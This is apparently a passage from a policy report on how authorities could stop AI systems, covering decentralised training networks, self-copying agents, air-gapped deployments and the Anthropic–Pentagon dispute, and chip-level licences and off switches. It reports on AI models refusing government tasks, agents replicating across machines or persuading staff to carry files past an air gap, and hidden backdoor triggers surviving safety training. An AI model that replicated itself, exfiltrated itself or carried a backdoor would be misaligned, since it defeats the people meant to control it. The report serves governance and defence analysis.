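Covenant's participants each held the whole model. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe a system from the company Pluralis Research that gives each machine only one part. In July 2026 they reported using it to train a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer graphics chips, joined and left throughout the 40-day run.

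Agora divided the model's layers into seven stages. Coordinating programs called trainers sent each piece of text through one machine at each stage in turn, then back to work out the corrections. Several machines held copies of each stage and occasionally averaged their weights. If one disappeared, the trainers sent its work to another. According to the logs, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times.

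The system got 63% as much training from its computing power as a data centre with Nvidia H100 chips, so it needed about 1.6 times as much computing power to train the same model. That is impressive for unreliable home machines, but the model was small. By the same estimate as before, training it took 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, about an eighteenth of what Covenant-72B took.

Pluralis could have stopped the run easily. A single program, the Authorizer, decided which machines could join. Only Pluralis's own machines did the averaging, because an unreliable volunteer might leave halfway through. New machines got their starting weights from copies Pluralis had saved in cloud storage. Avraham and colleagues write that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". They want a later version to work without central coordination.

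Such a version would be hard to stop during training, but splitting the model also creates a weakness. A system with seven stages needs at least one working machine at every stage. If officials disabled every copy of one stage, the other six would be useless until somebody restored it. Avraham and colleagues also tested smaller models and found that training suffered when fewer than about 85% of machines took part in the averaging, but recovered once the system had dropped the failed ones. Disabling scattered machines would therefore slow a run temporarily.

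Pluralis aims to prevent participants from ever extracting the complete weights. If this works, nobody could run the finished model privately, which would make it easier to contain than Covenant-72B. But the network's members would control the only working copy, and no single owner could withdraw it.

### Whether open training can catch up

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had recently grown fivefold a year. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubted that the trends would continue, because catching up would require assembling an enormous amount of hardware.

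Epoch AI used two earlier networks to estimate how far open training networks could grow. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulate proteins for medical research, could at its peak have supported a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. That is about 40 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B and similar to that used for GPT-4, but well below the current frontier. Bitcoin's equipment is worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI could pay for a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI concluded that open networks could grow 30-fold to 3,000-fold but were unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

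The Folding@home comparison is probably generous, since protein simulations divide into independent pieces much more easily than training does. The bitcoin comparison holds only if participants could earn as much from training as miners earn from coins, and no training network has come close to paying that much.

Results since then suggest that growth is slower than 20-fold a year. Training INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Covenant-72B took eight times as much 16 months later, or growth of about fivefold a year. Frontier training is growing at the same rate, so the gap would never close if both continued at that pace. Two runs are thin evidence for a trend, but Agora's model was smaller than either.

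Adding participants also makes training less efficient. According to Epoch AI, going from one group of machines to eight lowers quality about as much as losing a third of the computing power, and a simple projection to 10,000 groups suggests a run would need six times as much computation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the results so far as promising mainly for models with a few billion parameters. It calls for standard comparisons of what training costs on open networks and in data centres. Until those comparisons exist, claims such as 0G Labs' 95% cost reduction deserve little weight.

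An open network that stays 1,000 times behind the frontier in computation will still eventually train models as capable as today's, because a fixed level of ability needs less computation each year. Epoch AI points out that this limits any regulation that relies on finding large data centres.

### Runs split across providers

The same methods would make it easier for one company to split a large run among several cloud providers, which Kryś and colleagues call "compute structuring". The difficulty then is noticing that a single company controls all the pieces.

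The training run in the earlier example used 145,000 chips and 200 megawatts. If it were divided among ten providers, each would still have to supply 14,500 chips and 20 megawatts, and probably more to make up for the loss of quality. Every provider would know it had an exceptionally large customer. A smaller run, just above a legal threshold, would be much harder to distinguish from ordinary business.

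Slow connections would no longer prevent splitting a training run between data centres. With Covenant's compression, an update for a model the size of DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion parameters) would be about 44 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line can send in 35 seconds. This weakens the argument in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that split runs would need large and visible fibre projects.

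Transformer's other argument is stronger. Only about a dozen companies own data centres that could together support a frontier run, according to the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz. A government can ask a dozen companies what their largest customers are doing, however many buildings those companies own. But it would need a way to combine their answers, since each provider might correctly report that its own customer was below the threshold.

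Kryś and colleagues suggest looking for groups of machines that regularly exchange data with the same outside addresses. The pattern may be faint. INTELLECT-1's machines, for example, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Ansari adds that classifiers for recognising AI training become less accurate when a run is spread across providers. Identity checks therefore become more important, because they can show that two customers have the same owner however rarely their machines communicate.

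The later stages of training are easier to spread out. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts its weights based on the results. Separate machines can produce the attempts, even with a slightly outdated version of the model. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way for INTELLECT-2, and the machines producing attempts used four times as much computing power as those updating the weights. But Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting, so even a company that promotes decentralised training evidently saw advantages in keeping the machines together.

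### Serving a model from many machines

Users can also spread a finished model across many places. The simplest way is for many people to run their own complete copies, as they already do with open-weight models. Each copy can keep running if the others stop, so an authority would have to find them one at a time.

Alternatively, several machines can share one copy of a model. Each holds some of the layers, and a request passes through them in order. An ordinary language model has to repeat this pass for every token it generates. If three machines in different cities each add 20 milliseconds per token, network delay alone adds 78 seconds to a thousand-word answer of about 1,300 tokens. In a data centre, the whole answer takes about ten seconds.

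Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, try to avoid this delay with a model that refines its whole answer in one journey across the network. To test speed and size, they served a model of up to 75.8 billion parameters from three machines connected by the public internet. The model they trained to produce text was far smaller, and they tested it only on predicting the text of Wikipedia articles. The paper comes from the start-up developing the system, so outside tests would be valuable. For now, an operator who wants to serve a capable model is much better off using one server than splitting the model between machines in different cities.

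Laws barely address either arrangement. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) notes that the computing thresholds in EU law and in the revoked US executive order cover training models but not serving them. He examined 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting models in use and found that commercial technology already exists for 15, though it mainly works when the company running the model cooperates. He judged none of the 20 adequate against a determined government running the model itself. Anyone who holds a model's weights can also retrain it to remove its built-in restrictions.

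A large service is still hard to spread over many places. Kryś and colleagues point out that the chips needed to run an open-weight model at scale are usually in large, expensive data centres. A service with millions of users also needs a way for customers to find it.

### Agents that could copy themselves

Officials worry most about an agent that sets up copies of itself without permission. The right response depends on what it copies. If the agent is a small program that sends requests to a hosted model, it can spread to almost any computer, but every copy depends on the model's provider, which can block them all. If it also copies an open model's weights, the provider has no control, but each copy needs a machine powerful enough to run the model.

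A self-copying agent that had to run the 167-gigabyte version of DeepSeek-V4 on each machine could not use most of the 1.6 million computers that Emotet infected. Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips in late 2025 were equivalent to 15.7 million H100s, enough for about two million eight-chip servers. Most of these chips are in professionally run data centres, where customers pay by the hour and might notice someone else using their machines. Smaller models can run on home computers, so this protection will weaken as they improve.

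Whether defenders win depends on how fast they remove copies compared with how fast new ones appear. Suppose there are 100 copies, and each makes a new one every two days on average. After a day there are 150, so defenders have to remove more than 50, a third of the total, just to reduce the number. Small differences have large effects:

| Share of copies removed each day | Copies after 30 days |
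|---|---|
| 27% | About 1,500 |
| 33.3% | About 100 |
| 40% | About 4 |

Real agents would not spread this regularly, because they would run short of suitable machines and defenders would learn to recognise them. The calculation still suggests tracking the number of new victims. If that number keeps rising while teams report successful removals, the teams are too slow and should look for something all the copies need, such as a payment account, a stolen credential or a shared security flaw. Fixing the flaw prevents new copies on every machine that gets the fix, whereas switching off one server removes only one copy.

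### Would governing AI mean governing all computing?

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks the whole approach is mistaken. In *It's just distributed computing*, he argues that "AI" is a label for many different uses of a worldwide system made up of data, computing power, networks and software. He examined five proposals for governing AI and concluded that they would work only if authorities controlled all four parts, so governing AI would mean "total control of distributed computing". An earlier version, *Rethinking AI Governance* (Mueller, 2024), lists what this would require, including controls on making and selling chips, regulation of cloud companies and rules on distributing software. He warns of harm to free expression and competition, and doubts that it could work when no state has authority over the whole system.

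He would regulate particular uses instead. A hospital's diagnostic tool and a bank's lending software cause different problems, and regulators already know something about hospitals and banks.

Kryś and colleagues make the best opposing case, although their paper does not respond to him directly. They argue that training with less communication changes where the chips can be but does not reduce the number needed. Companies with vast numbers of chips can also adopt any improvement that the open networks invent. The fast memory in advanced chips can account for nearly half their cost, so most people cannot afford them. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls and other limits on chips to remain relevant for the foreseeable future.

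Each argument is right about a different kind of system. A government trying to stop anyone from running a model like Covenant-72B would need the intrusive control that Mueller describes, because 20 servers can train such a model and a single server can run it. A government concerned with models that take 1,000 times as much computation can deal with about a dozen companies and leave nearly everyone else's computers alone. Mueller's objection becomes stronger as a given ability needs less hardware, because a government would have to watch smaller and smaller machines to keep controlling that ability.

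His alternative also has a gap. Rules about particular uses, such as those in hospitals and banks, apply to the institutions, but the agent in the earlier scenario was an intruder. These rules could require hospitals to defend themselves better, which would help against any attacker, but they would not give anyone the authority to turn off the servers the agent was attacking from.

### The case for decentralised AI

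People who build these networks mostly want to avoid depending on a few large companies. Toth and Oprisa argue that whoever controls the largest clusters of chips controls the frontier of AI. Avraham and colleagues hope contributors will own models together and share the income. Kryś and colleagues add that people might let a model learn from private records, such as conversations or data from their cars, if the records never left their own machines. Countries could also train models together without sending their citizens' data abroad.

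Training this way has been shown to be feasible, but most of the other benefits are still unproven. Covenant's participants trained on public web text, and a network that only well-funded server owners can join does not spread power very widely. The concern behind these projects is still reasonable. When the US government forced Fable 5 offline, British hospitals lost a model they were testing and could do nothing about it. A model running on machines in many countries would have kept running despite that order. It would also keep running despite a justified order, because its designers cannot make it resist only the unjustified ones.

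Kryś and colleagues suggest judging decentralised AI by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already do with other models. Covenant-72B adds little, because people could already download more capable open-weight models. Shutting such projects down now would give up their possible benefits for almost no gain in safety. The paper takes no position on whether decentralised AI is good or bad overall.

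Governments could ask for modest preparations while these networks still have identifiable organisers. A project above an agreed size could name a person who can pause training, test the pause once, and have outsiders check the model for dangerous abilities before it publishes the weights. Pluralis and Covenant AI could have done this with the controls they already had. Before the organisers of a later network remove its last central component, they should have to explain how anyone would stop a run that went wrong, since nobody will be able to pause the network on request after that.

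## Stopping a system that has no outside connection

An open training network is hard to stop because many people own the machines. An air-gapped system usually has a single owner, but it has no connection to outside networks, so nobody can send it a command from elsewhere. The air gap removes most of the ways outsiders can control a hosted system, but the owner can still walk in and turn the machines off. Whether an authority can stop such a system therefore depends mainly on whether the owner will obey.

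### How strict an air gap is

People use the term loosely, for arrangements that differ a great deal.

| Arrangement | Connection to the outside | How something could still get in or out |
|---|---|---|
| Software isolation on connected machines | A link that software is supposed to block | Past the software, as OpenAI's agents showed in 2026 |
| Closed network across many sites | None to the internet, but links between the sites | Through any of the sites, or through approved transfers |
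| One-way link | Equipment that passes data in one direction only | In the permitted direction |
| Machines in one locked room | None | On drives and laptops that people carry |

The US military's classified networks are closed networks of the second kind. They connect bases around the world while staying separate from the internet, so a harmful agent on one of them could reach many machines. An official who is told that a system is air-gapped can conclude that outsiders can't reach it, but still doesn't know how far the system's own connections extend.

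Armed forces and intelligence agencies use air gaps to protect secrets. Operators of nuclear plants and other industrial sites use them to keep intruders away from machinery. Banks and government departments that cannot let certain data leave the building or the country can now buy a cloud service that runs without an outside connection.

Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped is one such product. According to Google's documentation, its servers, storage and network equipment sit on the customer's premises, need no link to Google or the internet, and can stay disconnected permanently. Infrastructure operators maintain the hardware and install updates, platform administrators manage users and projects, and application operators run the software. A customer can use its own infrastructure operators or hire them from Google or another company. Google also offers its Gemini models on this equipment.

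A letter like the one that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June could make Google stop new deliveries and withdraw any staff on the site, but the customer's installed copy of Gemini would probably keep working.

### What the Pentagon feared

The question of a supplier's control came before two courts in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the current administration calls the Department of War. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers, through platforms run by Anthropic's partners. The terms of use prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

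In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI could do. On 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. The Pentagon then gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

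The government told a California court that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour before or during a military operation if the company felt someone had crossed its "red lines", according to AFP's *Anthropic AI an ‘unacceptable risk’ to military, US govt says* (2026). This fear arose from an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports, which Anthropic gave the court, that the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether the company would let its software keep working. Anthropic suggested he had misunderstood, and its chief executive had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

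In a filing to the federal appeals court in Washington on 22 April, Anthropic answered that it could not manipulate Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it on classified networks, AP's *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon’s claims about its control over AI technology* reports. The company said it had no back door or remote kill switch, and that its staff could not log in to a Pentagon system to change or disable a running model. Some Anthropic engineers have security clearances, but they could work on a deployed model only with the Pentagon's permission and under its supervision.

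### What the evidence showed about Anthropic's control

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026) gives the fullest account of the evidence. Nobody disputed that Anthropic's role in a deployment ended when it handed over the model, and the government offered nothing to rebut the company's evidence that it had no technical means of control afterwards.

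| What Anthropic might do | Before delivery | After the Pentagon deploys the model |
|---|---|---|
| Shape which tasks the model refuses | Yes, through training | No |
| Change the weights | Yes | No, although it can offer a replacement model |
| Read the Pentagon's prompts | There are none yet | No |
| Enforce its usage policy | By negotiating the contract | Only through the contract, because it has no technical means |
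| Shut the model down | By refusing to supply it | No |

Claude Gov included a monitoring tool that scored the risk of each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the tool could not intervene. An air gap therefore leaves the owner to notice trouble as well as stop it, even though the developer knows the model best.

By August the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin set aside one of the two designations and found that officials had unlawfully punished the company for criticising them.

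Anthropic's own staff supplied most of the technical evidence, which would normally call for caution. But the Pentagon and its contractors ran the networks and had every reason to look for a back door. Their failure to produce one is strong evidence that Anthropic had no remote switch.

The Pentagon and its cloud companies test each new version by giving it realistic prompts and examining the answers, but no set of prompts covers everything, so the tests could miss something that training might have left in the weights. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that a hidden trigger in a model can survive ordinary safety training. Their model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted flaws when the year was 2024. A malicious supplier could use such a trigger to make a model fail on a closed network without contacting it. Nobody in the Pentagon case produced evidence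 that Anthropic had done so. The supplier would also have to choose the trigger in advance, so it could not react to an operation it had not foreseen.

### Why the appeals court still ruled for the Pentagon

On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It disagreed with Lin mostly about the law. The statute in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the one in the Washington case covers any person who may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

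By then the government had also dropped its claim in this case that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The majority relied instead on what Anthropic does before deployment, when it trains restrictions into Claude, and each new version gives it another chance to do so. The judges wrote that the Pentagon could not avoid this by keeping the old version forever, because it cannot use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber".

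The judges also cited occasions when Claude had refused government tasks. In one case in 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. A model can refuse a task without any outside connection because the refusal comes from its weights. Such a refusal is more like a built-in fault than a switch the maker controls, and careful testing may reveal it beforehand.

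Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer add that the court gave weight to Anthropic's theoretical ability to send updates. But the evidence in California was that nobody can patch Claude like ordinary software. Anthropic has to train a new model, and the Pentagon has to test it and install it in place of the old one. An update therefore gives the supplier influence only if the customer accepts it, because a customer who refuses still has a working model, though one that falls further behind newer models each month.

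The filing and the ruling are compatible on the technical point. Anthropic had no way to stop a deployed copy during an operation, but it could slowly influence the Pentagon through the design of the next version. The ruling allows the government to treat that influence as a security risk, but it contains no finding that Anthropic could shut Claude down from outside.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate", like the words around it in the statute, should mean something deliberately deceptive, and that Congress had not meant to cover a contractor who openly enforced restrictions the government disliked. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that, under the majority's reading, a software company able to cut off a customer for not paying might also count as a supply-chain risk.

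The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to be able to shut down their models, but the ruling would give the Pentagon a reason to exclude a supplier with that ability. Congress could avoid the conflict by requiring the customer to hold the switch for any copy on a closed network. The law may change again. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November.

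An owner can stop an air-gapped system in minutes but may still depend on it for months. The Pentagon could have switched Claude off the day it made the designation. Instead, Hegseth required Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months so that the military could move to another supplier.

### What can still reach the system

An official who wants to stop an air-gapped system has fewer options than with a hosted one, and most of them are slow.

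| Lever | Who holds it | How soon it could work | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's own switch | The owner | Minutes | The owner has to want to use it |
| Physical access | The owner, or police with a court order | Hours to days | Officials have to know the building and get past its guards |
| Electricity | The utility and fuel suppliers | Hours to months | Batteries, generators and stored fuel |
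| Updates | The model's developer and other software suppliers | Months | The old version keeps working |
| Spare parts | Makers of chips and servers | Months to years | The owner can keep a stock |
| Staff | The owner, and any company that supplies workers | Days to months | The owner may be able to replace them |
| Purchase and power records | Chip sellers, utilities | Often before the system starts | They identify a site, but not what it is running |

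The operator's switch is simpler here than at a popular online service because, if the air gap has held, there are no customers' keys to revoke and no copies in other countries. The owner still needs a list of every machine and backup on the closed network, and someone on site who knows how to stop them. OpenAI can page its safety team when a monitor raises an alarm, but an alarm on an isolated network reaches no one unless the owner has staff on site to receive it.

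If the owner refuses to stop the system, physical access is the best alternative. A court can order a bank or a hospital within its jurisdiction to let officials in, but it cannot do that to a foreign army, and it cannot easily send police into its own country's intelligence agency. Control of the systems that these organizations run therefore depends on their commanders and on whoever oversees them.

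Cutting off electricity works at an air-gapped site as it does at any other, with the same delays from backup power. But a small system is easy to keep running. Ten eight-chip servers draw about 110 kilowatts, which a single diesel generator can supply.

**Updates** matter less than for most software. A finished model keeps working after its developer releases a better one. People do discover security flaws in the programs around it, but an intruder can't use them without first getting inside. A supplier can therefore put pressure on the owner by withholding updates, but the owner may be able to withstand it for years.

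**Spare parts** are a slow lever too. While training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 chips, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and faulty chips or chip memory caused about half of them:

1. About 200 faults in 54 days is roughly 1,350 a year.
2. Divided among 16,384 chips, that is one fault a year for every 12 chips.
3. An eight-chip server would therefore have a fault about every 18 months, and a site with 100 servers would have about 65 a year.

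A restart clears some faults, and serving a model may strain chips less than training does. An owner can also take parts from one server to repair another. An export ban would wear down a large site over several years, but it would have little effect on someone with one server and a spare.

Staff can matter more than equipment. For example, a customer that hires its infrastructure operators from Google depends on people Google can withdraw. Employees can also tell a regulator that a system exists, which may be the only way anyone outside learns what it does.

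**Purchase and power records** remain available when a system is air-gapped because they come from outside the system. Disconnecting a frontier training run would hide its traffic and logs, but not the chips it uses or the power they draw. A few servers running a finished model would be as hard to notice offline as they are online.

### How Stuxnet crossed an air gap

The best-known attack on an isolated system was against Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz, which kept its control equipment off the internet. In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a program that could travel on USB drives and searched for the particular industrial controllers the plant used. It changed the speed of the centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, while showing operators normal readings.

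The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of nearly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Researchers and journalists widely attribute the attack to the United States and Israel, although neither government has officially acknowledged it.

Stuxnet is good evidence that an air gap can fail, but it is a poor model for a kill switch. Its makers could not count on sending it instructions once it was inside, so they had to decide beforehand what it would do. That took detailed knowledge of the plant and probably years of preparation. The program also spread far beyond its target, to about 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran. The damage was temporary, because Iran replaced the machines and went on enriching uranium.

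The same approach would probably achieve even less against an AI model. Iran had to build and install new centrifuges, whereas an owner with a clean offline backup of the weights can restore a damaged model in hours. Destroying the chips would do more lasting harm, but a government that can reach them secretly might do better to seize them. For an ordinary company in a country with working courts, an order to the owner would be faster and would not affect other people's computers.

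Stuxnet matters more as a warning to owners, because people carried it across the air gap without knowing and could carry something out the same way. An employee could leave with a complete model on a portable drive. An agent that could not reach the internet might persuade a worker to take a file out for it. Owners who rely on an air gap to contain a dangerous model have to control drives, laptops and visitors as carefully as cables.

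### Models that no supplier can recall

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets much of the independence that the Pentagon had with Claude Gov, without needing a contract or security clearance. The user's machine may still be online, but the developer has no access to it.

Model weights are hard to take back, as Meta discovered in 2023. It had released its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone posted the weights publicly. Meta sent takedown notices to websites, but people kept sharing the files. A hosting platform can remove a model, which makes it harder for new users to find but doesn't affect existing copies.

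How much this matters depends on how good the downloaded models are. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese, need professional servers and trail the best closed models by some months. Models that run on a home computer are further behind. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best model able to run on one high-end gaming chip matched the leading models of six to twelve months earlier. The true delay may be longer, because the estimate used benchmarks, on which small models often do better than they do in real work.

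If that interval has held, a home computer in December 2026 can at best match the leading models of six to twelve months earlier. By withdrawing a hosted model, a provider can deny people a dangerous ability today, but within a year or so they may be able to get something similar from a model that nobody can withdraw. Defenders can use the delay to fix the weaknesses that the hosted model would have helped attackers exploit.

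American companies are already building on such models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) covers a report that the Republican chairs of two House committees published on 20 November. The chairs found that start-ups and large firms were adopting Chinese models because the models are cheap, effective and easy to customise. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years.

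The chairs were arguing for restrictions, so they had a reason to stress the difficulty, but their estimate is plausible. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, even though it had a single chain of command and could give its contractors orders. Private companies would first have to find the models, including any inside products they had bought. A company that had retrained a model on its own data would have to retrain the replacement too, then test everything that had depended on the old model.

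A copy of a Chinese model running on an American company's own machines poses a different security risk from a hosted service. The developer cannot read what the company types into the copy or switch it off. The remaining risk is whatever the developer put into the weights during training, which was also the appeals court's concern about Claude. The company can test for this, but its tests have the same limits as the Pentagon's.

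The main attraction for a hospital may be that the model cannot be recalled, so no foreign government can order it withdrawn. But the hospital's copy would also keep working if researchers found that the model gave dangerous advice, and the developer would not know which hospitals to warn.

The chairs recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open-weight models as an alternative. Such a ban relies on owners to delete their copies, which contractors will do to keep their government business but criminals will not. American open-weight models would ease the concern about Chinese training, but their developers could not recall them either.

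A restriction is easiest to follow before anyone has installed the model. For models already in use, regulators could require hospitals, utilities and other essential services to keep a current list of the models they run, with each one's version, the machines that hold it and the person who can stop it.

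## Building the off switch into the chip

Suppose someone runs an open-weight model on a few offline servers in a locked room, with a generator for power. Outsiders might need months to stop it, if they could find it. But the owner had to get the AI chips from somewhere. If the chips needed regular permission to keep working, an authority could stop the system by withholding it, without finding the room.

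Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that an "off" signal cannot reliably reach chips that are offline, shielded and in an unknown place. Petrie therefore proposes a *dead man's switch*, which makes the chips stop by default, like the handle on a train that applies the brakes when the driver lets go.

### Permission that runs out

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed such *operating licences* for AI chips in 2024. Petrie's version uses digital signatures. A licensing authority signs permits with a secret *private key*. Every chip contains the matching *public key*, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. Renewal works as follows:

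1. The chip generates a long random number, and its owner sends the number to the authority.
2. If the authority agrees to renew, it signs a permit that is valid only for that number.
3. The chip checks the signature and the number. An old permit, or one for another chip, fails the check.
4. The chip adds the permitted amount of work to its allowance, then subtracts from the allowance as it computes.
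5. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops.

None of this requires a live connection. The owner of an air-gapped system could carry the numbers out on a portable drive and bring the permits back the same way. If the owner refused, the system would keep running only until its allowance was used up.

Petrie's allowance also resets to zero whenever the chip loses power. If officials cut power to the servers even briefly, the chips could not restart without new permits.

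A licence can expire after a set time or after a set amount of computation. A time limit needs a clock that the owner cannot slow down or reset. A computation limit needs no such clock, but the owner can make the allowance last longer by running the chip more slowly. In the earlier training example, each chip performed about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so a 30-day allowance would be about 10^21 FLOP. A server using the finished model to answer users at a tenth of that rate could run for 300 days on the same allowance and produce about 80 million replies. Smaller allowances would run out sooner, but owners would have to renew them more often.

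The chip could slow down instead of stopping. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) allows for either, and Ansari describes a RAND scheme in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal performance. At that speed, a 100-day training run would take 27 years. A server that normally gave 250,000 replies a day could still give about 2,500, which might be enough for a criminal group.

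### What chipmakers have built since 2024

No AI chip on the market is known to contain a switch like Petrie's, but some of the parts exist. Nvidia's H100 has secret keys fused into it at the factory, checks that its basic control software (*firmware*) carries a valid signature, and can prove its identity to a remote computer. It also has counters that record how many operations it performs. However, engineers designed the counters to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a licence because firmware can access them. Intel already sells processors with features that customers unlock by paying for a licence.

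A quicker route would use firmware alone. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) estimates that existing chips could support licences within a year if they had three fairly common features: firmware verification, protection against reinstalling old firmware, and secure memory that keeps its contents without power. There is no evidence yet from chips in use that this design works.

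Building the switch into the hardware would take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate in the CNAS proposal that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years for development, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If companies began in January 2027, that would happen between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

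An authority may want to know where a chip is before renewing its licence. A *location check* measures how quickly the chip answers a message from a trusted server at a known place. The chip signs its answer with its own secret key, so another machine cannot answer for it.

No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on the chip's distance. If the answer returns in 10 milliseconds:

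1. The signal spent at most 5 milliseconds, or 0.005 seconds, travelling each way.
2. Light travels about 300,000 kilometres per second.
3. 300,000 × 0.005 = 1,500, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server.

The true distance is usually much shorter, because signals in ordinary optical fibre travel at about two-thirds the speed of light and cables rarely run straight. An owner can add delay to make a chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem closer.

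If a chip answered a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it could not be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away. A 20-millisecond answer would prove little, because the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 kilometres, including Hong Kong. Checks from several servers narrow the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a system of several dozen servers could run for less than $1 million over several years.

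A smuggler could leave a device in Malaysia to pass the server's messages to a chip in China, but the extra journey would add delay. To cheat successfully, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and put it in a machine near the server. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration of location verification on H100 chips.

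A location check fails if the chip has no connection, because a chip that does not respond might be broken, in storage, air-gapped or smuggled. An authority can investigate the chip, but the check will not stop it from running. A licence that expires will stop the chip without anyone having to judge why it did not respond. An authority could combine the two by renewing a connected chip's licence only after the chip passes a location check, and requiring owners of offline chips to accept an inspection instead.

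### What is ready now

Ansari's April 2026 review rated 20 ways of governing AI through hardware on a four-level scale. Seven monitor what chips are doing, six verify an owner's claims, and seven enforce rules. Some methods appear at more than one level because their simpler versions are closer to ready.

| Rating | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready now | Cloud billing records, recognising AI work from its computing pattern, power monitoring, trade data | Physical inspection | Suspending cloud accounts, export controls, licences based on developers' reports |
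| Near-term | Identity checks, software location checks, a register of chips | Chips that prove their identity and firmware, using existing security features | Limits on the size of chip clusters, wider controls on chipmaking |
| Needs research and development | Counting operations securely on the chip | Proof of how a developer trained a model | Off switches, remote disabling, licences enforced by the chip |
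| Speculative | None | Training runs that several parties must approve | Limits on connections between chips, built into the chips |

Everything that can stop a system today works from outside the chip. The methods that would matter most for an international treaty, including off switches and secure counting, are among the least developed.

The review surveys published work and includes no new hardware tests. Where sources disagreed about how ready a method was, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. A company may have an unpublished prototype, but a government planning for an emergency next year should not rely on one.

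### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers are close to requiring some form of tracking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop companies that lawfully buy advanced AI chips from diverting them to China. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to none in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

The bill has since become part of the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include it. Both houses still have to pass the defence bill, and the president has to sign it.

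The version that Eastland describes would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, so exporters might be able to comply without adding any new feature to the chip. A July 2025 draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would have allowed this by accepting on-site audits or certificates from American companies that control the chips as alternatives to location checks through a trusted server.

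Deadlines have also varied between versions. The Senate bill gave exporters 180 days, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, while an August 2025 House amendment gave the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025).

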